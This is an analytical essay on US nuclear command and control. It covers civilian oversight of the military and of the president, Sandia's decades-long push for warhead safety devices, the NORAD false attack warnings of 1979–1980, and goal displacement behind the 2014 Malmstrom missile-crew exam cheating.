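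Another reply, the Foreign Policy Research Institute article *Principled Agents*, accepts much of agency theory but also tries to explain the agent's preferences. It argues that the four American services interpret ambiguous policies through their own cultures, and that they bargain with civilians twice, first when they give advice and again when they carry out the decision. An officer whom agency theory would call a shirker may sincerely be interpreting an unclear order the way his service taught him.

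This fits the early history of the lock well. Policy on the Minuteman was unclear in 1963, when the department was waiting for a feasibility report, and SAC later filled in the details as one would expect of a command that prized readiness. Culture can explain why *b* was so high for SAC, when others might have considered a few seconds of dialing a trivial burden.

Incentives seem to explain the 1977 decision better than culture does. There is no sign that SAC's culture had changed by then, but the cost of paying its crews had become a pressing concern, and its policy on the lock changed with it. The explanations also lead to different advice. If *Principled Agents* is right, civilians can prevent many departures just by writing clearer orders. This costs less than inspections and is worth trying first, though it would not have stopped a deliberate violation like the one at Malmstrom.

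### Controlling the president

Locks and codes are meant to keep the military from acting without the president. The current debate is more about whether anyone should be able to restrain the president, who can still order a nuclear strike alone. In 1976 the political scientist George Quester asked Congress whether earlier generations, in trying to control the military, had left the president "too uncontrolled." Lewis and Tertrais think the answer is a qualified yes.

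Lewis and Tertrais suggest requiring the president, if time permits, to consult at least the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before deciding to use nuclear weapons. None of them would have a veto, and Congress would have no share in the decision. Critics of such ideas worry that an enemy would doubt the resolve of a country whose leaders must confer first. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries regard countries that decide collectively, such as Britain or India, as less credible.

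Feaver was more cautious in 2017. Some reformers wanted additional cabinet members to certify a launch order, and others wanted to list situations in which the president must consult Congress. He thought such proposals raised hard constitutional questions, and warned that subordinates could find ways around a drastic technical fix. He preferred to spend money on giving the president more time, for example through missile defenses and better communications with advisers.

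CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* locates the weakness in giving the decision to one elected civilian. This gives enormous influence to whoever supplies that person's information and options, which in a nuclear crisis is mainly the military, even though the arrangement looks like the strongest possible civilian control. In the terms of agency theory, an agent that chooses the options can shape the decision without disobeying.

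General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, believed this had happened. Official policy was that the country could absorb a first wave of attack and then respond. Butler, quoted in Blair (2014), said that the planners never accepted this and built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. The president would still have been free to refuse, and no one would have broken a rule. Requiring him to consult three more people would have helped only a little, since they would all have had the same few minutes to judge the same warning from the same commands. Feaver's advice to buy time seems better suited to this problem, because with more time a president could ask for a choice that the planners had not prepared.

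## Warhead safety devices and who paid for them, 1961 to 1990

Preventing a warhead from exploding in a burning aircraft depends on devices inside the weapon. Engineers at Sandia, the civilian laboratory responsible for those devices, argued about them for most of three decades with the armed services, and sometimes with their own managers. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the fullest insider account. Stevens ran Sandia's nuclear safety department and names the people he thinks obstructed it, so he is well informed but not neutral.

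### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. According to Sandia reports from the following month, published by the National Security Archive, the first bomb behaved as if it had been dropped in an attack. As it came loose, the forces on it pulled the lanyards that removed its safety pins. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through its normal arming sequence as it fell. It did not explode because its arm/safe switch was in the "safe" position.

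The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that hitting the ground turned the indicator on its switch to "armed". The impact also damaged the switch contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation.

Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. He called his memo "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I Learned to Mistrust the H-bomb", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. The public learned of the memo only in September 2013, when the journalist Eric Schlosser gave it to the Guardian, as Connecticut Public (2013) reported.

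Jones counted three of the bomb's four safety devices as failures, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). But at least some of them did what they were meant to do when a bomb leaves a bomber. The problem was that one event, the plane's breakup, set off all three. The fourth device worked as intended, so the outcome was not pure luck, but it was a weak last defense. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and the impact had turned the second bomb's switch.

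The history of the lanyards complicates the usual picture of reckless generals and careful engineers. General Power of SAC proposed removing them in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better operationally. A program to remove them was already under way when the plane broke up.

### The numerical standard of 1968

In the 1960s a typical weapon specification required that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation not exceed one in a million, but it was unclear whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole arsenal. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on nuclear weapons, noticed the ambiguity. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the national risk would be about one in 100, which no politician could defend.

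Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set two limits on the chance that malfunctioning components would cause a detonation before anyone launched or armed the weapon. In normal storage and operation, the limit is 1 in 10⁹ over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it is 1 in 10⁶ per accident or exposure. Neither limit covers the chance that someone arms the weapon on purpose.

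For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the first limit implies a total risk of about 1 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The Archive's summary describes the standard as an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of that size. That figure would follow from the first limit if weapons lasted ten years, but it does not match the second limit, which applies per accident.

The second limit allows for many accidents. Suppose that each of the Air Force's 25 aircraft accidents up to January 1968 had exposed four bombs, for a total of 100 exposures. If every bomb had met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear detonation would have been about 1 in 10,000. If the true risk per exposure had been 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been almost 10 percent, and at 1 in 100 it would have been 63 percent. None of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which is decent evidence against a risk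 of 1 in 100 per exposure but not enough to distinguish between the two lower risks.

Walske wrote that he did not expect the new standard to increase development time or costs, which probably helped it pass without a dispute. He could expect this because the standard applied to future weapons. The dispute was over the thousands of older weapons already in service.

### Sensing an intended flight

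In the 1950s and 1960s, Sandia's engineers developed environmental sensing devices, which keep a circuit open until the weapon has gone through something like the acceleration of a launch. They did so because two switches of the same kind would be a weak defense against stray electricity, since one fault could close both.

Such a sensor would not be enough for an accident like Goldsboro, because a bomb that falls from a plane under its own parachute makes roughly the flight the sensor is designed to detect. The weapon must also require a signal that someone meant to drop it. In 1966 Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia manager, argued for switches that would respond only to a unique signal, instead of the simple 28-volt current that existing switches accepted.

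Sandia combined two safety ideas in 1972. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford, describes the result. The parts critical to detonation sit behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two "strong links". One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other closes when the weapon moves as it would in its intended flight. A "weak link" is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and in a fire or crash it breaks before the strong links can give way.

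Tests and analysis suggested that each strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. If the two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than 1 in a million. Checking each link separately also takes far fewer tests. Engineers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can be about 95 percent confident that a link's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they would need 3 million tests to show a rate below 1 in a million directly. The calculation is wrong if one cause can defeat both links, just as one explosion could have set off all the warning signals at Thule.

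### What each side stood to lose

The services had several reasons to resist. In 1959 General Power expressed the "always" half of the dilemma, writing that safety had to be balanced against "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". Safer weapons could also be heavier. Drell and his colleagues noted that explosives that resist fire and impact have only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the usual kind. The "super-safe" bomb that Sandia studied between 1968 and 1970 was several inches wider, and Stevens doubted that the Air Force would want it. The panel called the electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive, but refitting old warheads used money and factory capacity that the services wanted for new ones.

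Some pride was also involved. When Sandia's staff called their sensing devices "goofproofers", Air Force officers told them the service had no "goof off" personnel.

Sandia's interests conflicted. Its engineers tended to stay for their whole careers, and Stevens recalls them joking that nobody could bury past mistakes deep enough. They therefore had a reason to fix old weapons, but also a reason not to admit that the weapons needed fixing. The laboratory also competed for work. Its rival at Livermore blamed Sandia's safety system for the enormous cost of the B77, a bomb canceled in December 1977, and then promoted a safety device of its own. A skeptical officer could reasonably have suspected Sandia of finding faults so that it could sell the fixes.

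### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk and should get the new system. His vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed and took the proposal to Sandia's top managers on 1 February 1974.

Sandia's managers rejected a proposal to recommend refitting the older weapons. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that the recommendation would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway, and that the work would divert resources from more challenging research. This is the sort of parochial interest Sagan describes, though here it came from the laboratory rather than the military.

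Fowler and Peurifoy then briefed the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. On 15 November 1974 Fowler put their warning in a letter. He proposed retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four more. He also wanted the commission to tell the secretary of defense about the danger and to recommend that, in the meantime, the military keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

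Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, in the form of requests for more studies. Sandia invited officials to see weapon parts that its engineers had burned and crushed, in what became known as the "Burned-Board Briefing". Walske's successor, Donald Cotter, reacted so angrily that Stevens thought his comments "defied reason". Cotter had worked at Sandia in the 1960s. In 1965 he recalled a paper by Tom Brumleve, an engineer who wanted Sandia to reform its approach to safety, and told Brumleve to support his views with specific cases. Peurifoy later declined to approve the rewritten version for publication. How Cotter and Peurifoy responded to safety criticism depended partly on the jobs they held at the time.

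In the joint study that followed, in 1975 and 1976, analysts could not predict when a weapon would detonate under some accident conditions, or even say how unsafe it was. Richard Brodie, a retired Air Force colonel who had worked for Cotter and then joined Sandia, described this problem in a 1987 history that the Archive summarizes. Sandia thought the uncertainty justified action. Senior officials pointed out that no weapon had ever detonated by accident and decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough. Sandia had to prove that the weapons were dangerous, and the side that has to prove its case usually loses when nobody can calculate the risk.

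Brodie drew up a refit plan in 1977, and it reached the Pentagon in September 1978. Studies at Sandia had identified four weapons as needing "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules antiaircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. On 20 March 1979 the Pentagon endorsed the goal of a safer stockpile but said it preferred to replace old weapons and would consider refits only if they did not interfere with producing new ones. It accepted two of the proposed refits, asked for further study of ten weapons and wanted to exclude 17.

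The government carried out only three hardware refits under this program. It met the goals for six weapons in all, partly through early retirements and changes in deployment. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the means to improve safety had existed since 1973 but that modifications had begun only in 1984.

### A new bomb with a bypass

New weapons were easier to equip with safety devices than old ones, but they did not always get the full benefit. The new safety system entered the stockpile in 1977 with the B61-5 bomb. One of the planes that would carry the bomb, the aging F-4 fighter, lacked the equipment to send the signals it required, so the Air Force had Sandia add an external switch that could bypass one of the two safety components. Under the proposed rules, ground crews would set the switch to bypass when they loaded the bomb and leave it there while the plane was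 on alert.

Sandia objected to the rules on 23 December 1977. Electrical faults in F-4s had sent stray voltages toward bombs several times in the previous four years, and one had operated a safety component. Officials at the new Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons laboratories that year, told Sandia to send future comments through a field office. A review team that included Leon Smith of Sandia visited an air base in West Germany and recommended approving the rules. Smith still thought crews could meet their deadline if they waited until just before takeoff to set the bypass. Sandia did not press the point, partly because the F-4 would soon stop carrying nuclear bombs.

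This was a reasonable compromise for a short time on an old plane. But anyone who counted every B61-5 as a modern, safe weapon would have been wrong about the ones on alert F-4s, much as McNamara had been wrong about the launch locks.

### The explosion at Damascus

On 18 September 1980, during maintenance on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, an airman dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the silo and pierced a fuel tank. Early the next morning the missile exploded, killing one man and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. Schlosser built his history *Command and Control* (2013) around the accident.

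The warhead was a close relative of the B53 bomb, one of the four urgent cases. The Air Force could fairly point out that even this old design had survived an exploding missile, but one survival is weak evidence that the design was safe. The government decided the following year to retire the Titan II, and the last one came off alert in 1987. There is little sign that the explosion sped up the refits of other weapons.

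### How the SRAM-A came off alert

By the late 1980s, Sandia was most worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that sat loaded on B-52s at SAC bases. Its W69 warhead lacked the modern safety system. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another plane crashing into a parked bomber, could have scattered plutonium or possibly set off a nuclear explosion. People who had raised the issue since 1974 were usually told that a replacement was coming, but according to Stevens's timeline, the government canceled one replacement or upgrade after another.

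Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programs in February 1988 and got no reply. Early the next year, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, prepared to send a letter that his staff had addressed to the department's undersecretary. Welber wanted to stay on good terms with the people he reported to, so he softened the letter and sent it instead to the lower-ranking official who had ignored Peurifoy, who did not reply to him either.

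A visit by Senator John Glenn to New Mexico on 26 April 1989 broke the deadlock. Glenn was there to help a fellow senator's reelection campaign, and Peurifoy briefed them both. Glenn asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem, and promised to raise it with him. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had led a review of the safety program, was soon due to present the case to Watkins and the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend, but Peurifoy's superiors at first refused to approve the trip.

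The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were now safe, but that testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this claim. The Washington Post published the SRAM-A story within days. Cheney took the missile off alert in June and made the ban permanent in December. Stevens dismisses the popular idea that the laboratory directors brought this about, and says the questions had caught them by surprise.

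By then, outside reviews had supported Sandia's claims, but some of them had relied on Sandia's own people. Peurifoy and Stevens had both advised Moe's panel, and Stevens had helped draft background material for the 1985 task group. A joint study of the SRAM-A, finished in July 1990, also found the missile's safety inadequate. A Pentagon official who had resisted Sandia's campaign wrote the study's terms, but Sandia's specialists did much of the analysis. Drell's panel was the most independent, and it agreed that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade.

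Congress asked the physicist Ray Kidder for his own assessment that year, and he was more reassuring. He wrote in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that the nuclear safety record of American weapons "has been perfect". This was correct, but nobody at Sandia had disputed it.

Around 1990, only 52 percent of the stockpile had the modern electrical system. Most of the remaining problem disappeared when the Cold War ended. Mello (1995), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, quotes a Pentagon official who told Congress in March 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons". The Pentagon had preferred retirement all along. This made sense as a way to save money, but it left many unsafe weapons in service for fifteen years.

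### When finding faults is somebody's job

Sagan's theory usually explains how a unit's interests make an organization less safe, but at Sandia the interests of a few people made the country safer. Peurifoy, whose job made him responsible for the weapons, pushed for safety, as did a safety department, which became more important as it found more faults. The laboratory as a whole doesn't deserve the credit, because its managers rejected the refits in 1974, partly to protect the laboratory's reputation.

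Richard Shay represented the Atomic Energy Commission on the groups that reviewed each weapon system. Dissenting members could attach a minority opinion, and they wrote about fifty between 1960 and 1975. More than 90 percent came from the commission's representative, the only civilian with a vote. In a review of the Navy's Polaris missile that began in 1970, Shay worried that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits. Two military members agreed with him but withdrew their support after the Navy offered some quick fixes. Shay persisted until his superiors arranged for him to brief Walske, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. In 1974 Shay got a raise for his safety work.

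Shay did not work for the Navy, so he could cost it millions without hurting his career. Military members sometimes showed similar independence by joining the minority opinions. Those who did were most often officers from a joint command on the same base as Sandia, who had easy access to its technical analysis. The Air Force and Navy members, whose offices were only a few miles away, sided with the civilian much less often.

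Independence would have achieved little without technical authority. Shay won because Sandia's metallurgists helped him show that someone could get through the shield around the circuits. In another review, of an Army antimissile system, an official told Walske that his committee did not recognize the 1968 figures. Jack Hickman, a Sandia analyst, then found a single electrical fault that could have fired the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. Bell Telephone Laboratories, Sandia's corporate parent, was responsible for those circuits, which is some evidence that Sandia's analysts did not look for faults only in their rivals' work.

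Sandia's engineers had expertise and some independence, but their SRAM-A campaign still took sixteen years. Sandia could make recommendations but had no authority to take missiles off bombers. Its warnings went to officials who would have had to disrupt their own programs to act on them, and who changed frequently while the engineers stayed. In 1977 Cotter cut his nuclear safety staff from three officers to one. The top weapons job at the Energy Department had no permanent occupant for more than three years before October 1990. Secrecy kept the dispute from voters and most of Congress, so nobody faced political consequences for waiting. The panel wrote that the SRAM-A came off alert "following public disclosure of the safety concern".

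The government sometimes acted faster, and the panel praised it for quickly modifying some nuclear artillery shells after the discovery of a serious safety problem. Stevens may also make too much of luck in the SRAM-A case, because someone might have leaked the story even without Glenn's visit, but an engineer's warning should not depend on a senator happening to campaign nearby.

Drell and his colleagues wanted to make such access routine by letting the laboratory directors take exceptional safety concerns straight to the secretaries of defense and energy. They also proposed that "red teams" look for flaws in every weapon, and that nobody examine a weapon they had helped develop. They objected that the services chaired the existing safety groups, and that most members reported to the service that would use the weapon. They also noticed that a one-star admiral headed the main safety committee,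 which had some two-star members, so doing his job well could damage his career. They wanted the burden of proof to fall on whoever claimed that a weapon was safe, the reverse of what Sandia had faced in the 1970s.

The federal government soon lost interest in some of this. In 1994, citing efficiency, it merged that committee with another over the written objection of Richard Hahn, one of the committee's original members from the Energy Department.

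## False attack warnings at NORAD, 1979 to 1980

Sandia's engineers spent years warning about accidents that had not yet happened. A false attack warning is harder to ignore because it appears on screens at several command posts, where everyone on duty can see that something has gone wrong. A nuclear command should therefore be more likely to learn from false warnings than from its other mistakes.

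### A test tape and a missile heading for Tampa, 1962

When the Cuban missile crisis began, America's missile warning radars all faced north. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars toward Cuba: Moorestown in New Jersey, Laredo in Texas and Thomasville in Alabama. Kelly (2012), in *Operation Falling Leaves*, quotes at length from Sagan's account of how they performed. Thomasville was out of service more than 16 percent of the time, and Laredo did not begin operating until the night of 28 October.

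That morning, Moorestown warned NORAD that a nuclear attack would strike Tampa, Florida, at 9:02, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan writes that officers discovered the mistake only after the expected explosion did not occur. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and the control room took it for a real one. A satellite also came into view while the tape was running. Moorestown's crews expected at most about five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact, so without a second radar to consult, they could do little but wait.

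Sagan credits the Air Defense Command with "rapid organizational learning" for arranging advance notice of test launches after the Titan II scare at the same radar two days earlier. But advance notice of real launches could not prevent a false warning caused by a test tape. The official reports written after the crisis recorded no serious false warnings and recommended using the same emergency system again. Sagan found at least three false warnings in the logbooks. Someone may have left them out to avoid embarrassment or because an alarm with a simple explanation did not seem worth reporting. Either way, a NORAD officer who read the official reports in the 1970s would not have learned that a test tape could be mistaken for an attack.

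### The test attack of November 1979

By 1979 the warning system was much better. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and radars tracked the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an inquiry by two senators, explains that the satellites and one type of radar reported to NORAD and also directly to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers could compare these reports with the version that NORAD's computers had processed.

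On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass attack. A National Security Archive headline gives the number of missiles on the screens as 1,400. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a cover note by Odom, a White House military aide. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. In less than six minutes, they had concluded that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, probably because it counts until NORAD's formal assessment.

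By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's version is probably more accurate. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret, and after another false warning the following June he told Carter plainly that bomber crews had started their engines.

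Brown and Carter were not told during the alarm, because the officers resolved it before the stage at which they would have called the president. It is less clear whether anyone woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In a well-known story, he was told at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming, and he was a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November, following the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House aide. Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and came from a fault that filled the screens with twos and zeros.

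Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a NORAD staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD had been testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live screens. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in a letter, which the Archive has published, that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both".

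Before the alarm, NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system and recommended a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused, citing a lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a repetition. The rule prohibited connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

Four months later, test data entered the system as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both errors. On 5 March, the computer at a new radar, not yet in service, processed a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, an operator in Australia, following a mistaken order, put a switch in the wrong position during a satellite test. NORAD's new precautions had not kept test data out of the warning system, but NORAD had become much better at preventing harm from it.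 For the second test, it had given everyone 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights and kept a telephone line open, and a general was supervising. Officers recognized both errors within minutes, and no forces reacted.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications computer began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

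On 28 May the false numbers lasted six seconds. On 3 June, SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to others. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The numbers vanished, came back as 2,020 land-based missiles, and then appeared at the Pentagon, where screens at one point showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly hit already. Brown gives these figures in *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum he sent to Carter four days later.

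The officers on duty suspected an error almost at once. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. But ending the alert took 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Such a conference also signaled the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, and the plane took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Much as Perrow would have expected, a step meant to reassure people had set off activity in another part of the system.

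Another false alarm occurred on 6 June. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate this alarm to the level of the earlier conference, and the president's command plane did not move. SAC's crews started their engines again, but the alert ended after 17 minutes. Brown wrote that a software change made after the first alarm had failed to prevent the second. Hart and Goldwater describe the second alarm as the result of an attempt to reproduce the first. Both accounts can be true, in which case NORAD was looking for the fault on equipment still connected to SAC, seven months after a test had caused the November alarm.

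### Whether the repairs addressed the causes

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the November and June failures had been preventable. It blamed faulty procedures and weak checks on outgoing messages. The main repairs, which it and the two senators describe, were these:

| Weakness | Repair | Effect |
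|---|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the live system | A separate test center, for $16 million | Removes the likely cause of the November alarm |
| Line checks looked like attack reports | A different format for line checks | Removes the design flaw behind the June alarms |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A screen showing outgoing warnings | Helps officers catch errors from any source |
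| Software did not check outgoing messages well enough | Programs that compare each message with the original data | Catches many errors besides this one |
| SAC started engines on any warning | In most cases, officers first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' | Limits the response to a false alarm |

These repairs went well beyond replacing a chip. Replacing it would have been a poor remedy, since Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again. The message format mattered more, because a line check that looks like an attack report needs only a few wrong digits to become one, whichever part produces them. The last repair moved SAC slightly from "always" toward "never", because comparing data takes time that bombers might not have in a real attack.

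The test center opened in September 1980. Hart and Goldwater report that officials approved it in less than two months, when approval normally took 12 to 18 months. NORAD had understood the problem before the November alarm, but the alarm made others more willing to pay for the solution.

### Two readings of the record

A defender of the high reliability school can point out that duty officers had a great deal of practice. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America. Four went to the next level, and none reached the last stage, which would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked, because people recognized the machines' errors. The comparison with 1962 also supports this view, since officers at Moorestown had to wait to see whether Tampa exploded, while officers in 1979 had good evidence of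 an error within a minute.

But the same inquiry found that NORAD had kept no records of false data caused by its own equipment before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. An organization determined to learn from small failures would at least have counted them. Later releases show that there were plenty of such failures. In June 1978 a computer mistake led to a seven-minute threat conference (Odom, *Daily Report Item*, 1978). In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile off Oregon, and Odom got a call at four in the morning that he found "chilling" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

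Sagan is much less impressed by the recovery. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his chapter "Learning by Trial and Terror", he argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes because they did not want to admit organizational failings and had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) gives some support for this. In it, the secretary suggested telling the public that human safeguards "will catch all false-alerts no matter how they are generated", which nobody could have known from a few successes.

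Sagan also warns that a false alarm might coincide with a real Soviet missile test. Brown put the number of tests at about 50 to 60 a year. If each test was visible for half an hour and the tests happened at random, a 33-minute alarm had a little under a 1 percent chance of overlapping with one. That chance is small for a single alarm, but alarms and tests would not be independent in a crisis, when both sides might be testing and exercising their forces. The United States also could not control how Soviet officers might react to an American alert by improving its own equipment, and the Soviet warning system had a serious false alarm in 1983.

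His claim that the same kind of fault returned is right about test data, which caused trouble in 1962, in November 1979 and twice in March 1980. It fits June less well because the chip failure was a new fault, although all these alarms depended on tests or line checks that looked like real warnings.

### How much self-interest explains

Honest error and complexity explain most of what went wrong at NORAD in 1979 and 1980. Self-interest isn't needed to explain the switch put in the wrong position in Australia or the chip failure. The political theory does little to explain these alarms, and stretching it to cover them would be a mistake.

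The story about the wrong tape seems to have misled the public more than the engineers, although it looks like the politics of blame. Hartinger's investigators did not settle on a culprit, and within weeks the State Department was telling NATO allies that no operator had been at fault. NORAD's staff could not easily have hidden the alarms the way someone had hidden the violation at Malmstrom, because SAC and the Pentagon had seen them too. But Brown did want the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity", partly to protect Soviet confidence in American control. If he had fully succeeded, NORAD would have lost some useful critics, such as Senator Gary Hart, who within weeks of the November alarm was asking why it tested software on a live system.

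Self-interest is easier to find in the history of NORAD's computers. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs made NORAD use the military's standard machines, which were too weak for the job. Adapting their software cost nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of NORAD's software budget. In 1977 reviewers recommended putting one manager in charge of all the contracts. The Air Force office in Massachusetts, which would have lost control of its own contracts, refused. The Air Force nevertheless accepted the system in September 1979, two months before the test attack, according to GAO. GAO blamed these decisions for years of delay, but not for the false alarms. The extra software costs may have left less money for a separate test computer, though GAO did not trace that connection.

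The investigators also had interests. Hart and Goldwater thought federal purchasing rules were leaving NORAD with obsolete computers. Representative Jack Brooks, after whom the law that created those rules was named, requested a report from GAO, which found that the rules were not to blame and faulted divided management instead. GAO had been making that diagnosis since 1978, before any of these alarms, so it did not invent it to please Brooks, even though the timing looks suspicious.

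Hart and Goldwater also noticed that SAC now managed the warning sensors, while NORAD still decided whether an attack was under way. They wanted one commander to manage the equipment but advised against letting the people who would respond to an attack also decide whether it was real. This separation had already been useful on 3 June, when SAC crews started their engines while NORAD was reporting no launches.

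In 1985 GAO testified that NORAD had dealt with the known causes but that "the false events have not stopped". GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work to replace the old computers, no phase of the five modernization programs was in operation. By 1991 GAO had found that the replacement would cost at least $360 million more than the Air Force had reported to Congress, and that the Air Force was postponing some requirements to stay within its near-term budget and schedule. Sagan's theory is more useful here than for the chip failure, because a program office that admits its true costs may lose its funding.

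## Missile crew exams at Malmstrom and goal displacement, 2014

Missile crews can make themselves look better trained than they are. On 15 January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency exams. According to the Air Force, none of them needed the answers to pass. They wanted perfect scores because their commanders had come to treat anything less as a failure.

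### How a means becomes an end

The sociologist Robert Merton explained goal displacement in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). His argument has four steps:

1. An organization needs its officials to act reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules.
2. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of what the rules were for.
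3. They then adapt badly when a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.
4. The discipline that makes the organization efficient in general therefore makes it inefficient in particular cases.

Merton thought organizations instill more devotion to rules than the work requires, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. Promotions, raises and pensions strengthen this devotion by rewarding people who conform. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years, although he had spent part of that time in Antarctica with an American expedition.

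Philip Selznick, another sociologist, added two ideas in the 1940s. The first was that an organization has to divide its work among units, and each unit develops its own aims, which its members may pursue at the expense of the official goal. The second came from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the South. To win local support, the agency let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies run much of its farm program, an arrangement Selznick called co-optation. These groups brought their own aims, and the agency ended up favoring better-off farmers and opposing other federal programs meant for poor ones.

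The fixation on narrow measures that Sagan describes can even affect how officers think about war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he writes that officers receive strict operational goals, so they may see victory as defeating the enemy without considering the war's wider political damage.

Merton's official obeys every rule, including those that have stopped making sense, but Sagan's officer, who is fixated on a measurement, may break rules to improve it, as happened at Malmstrom.

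### The cheating

Investigators found the cheating by accident. They were looking into illegal drug use by Air Force officers, including three at Malmstrom, and discovered test material on the officers' phones. At the *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), held on 27 March, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, said the cheating might have gone on from November 2011 to November 2013. Four officers were at the center of the ring, and one text message included a photograph of a classified answer.

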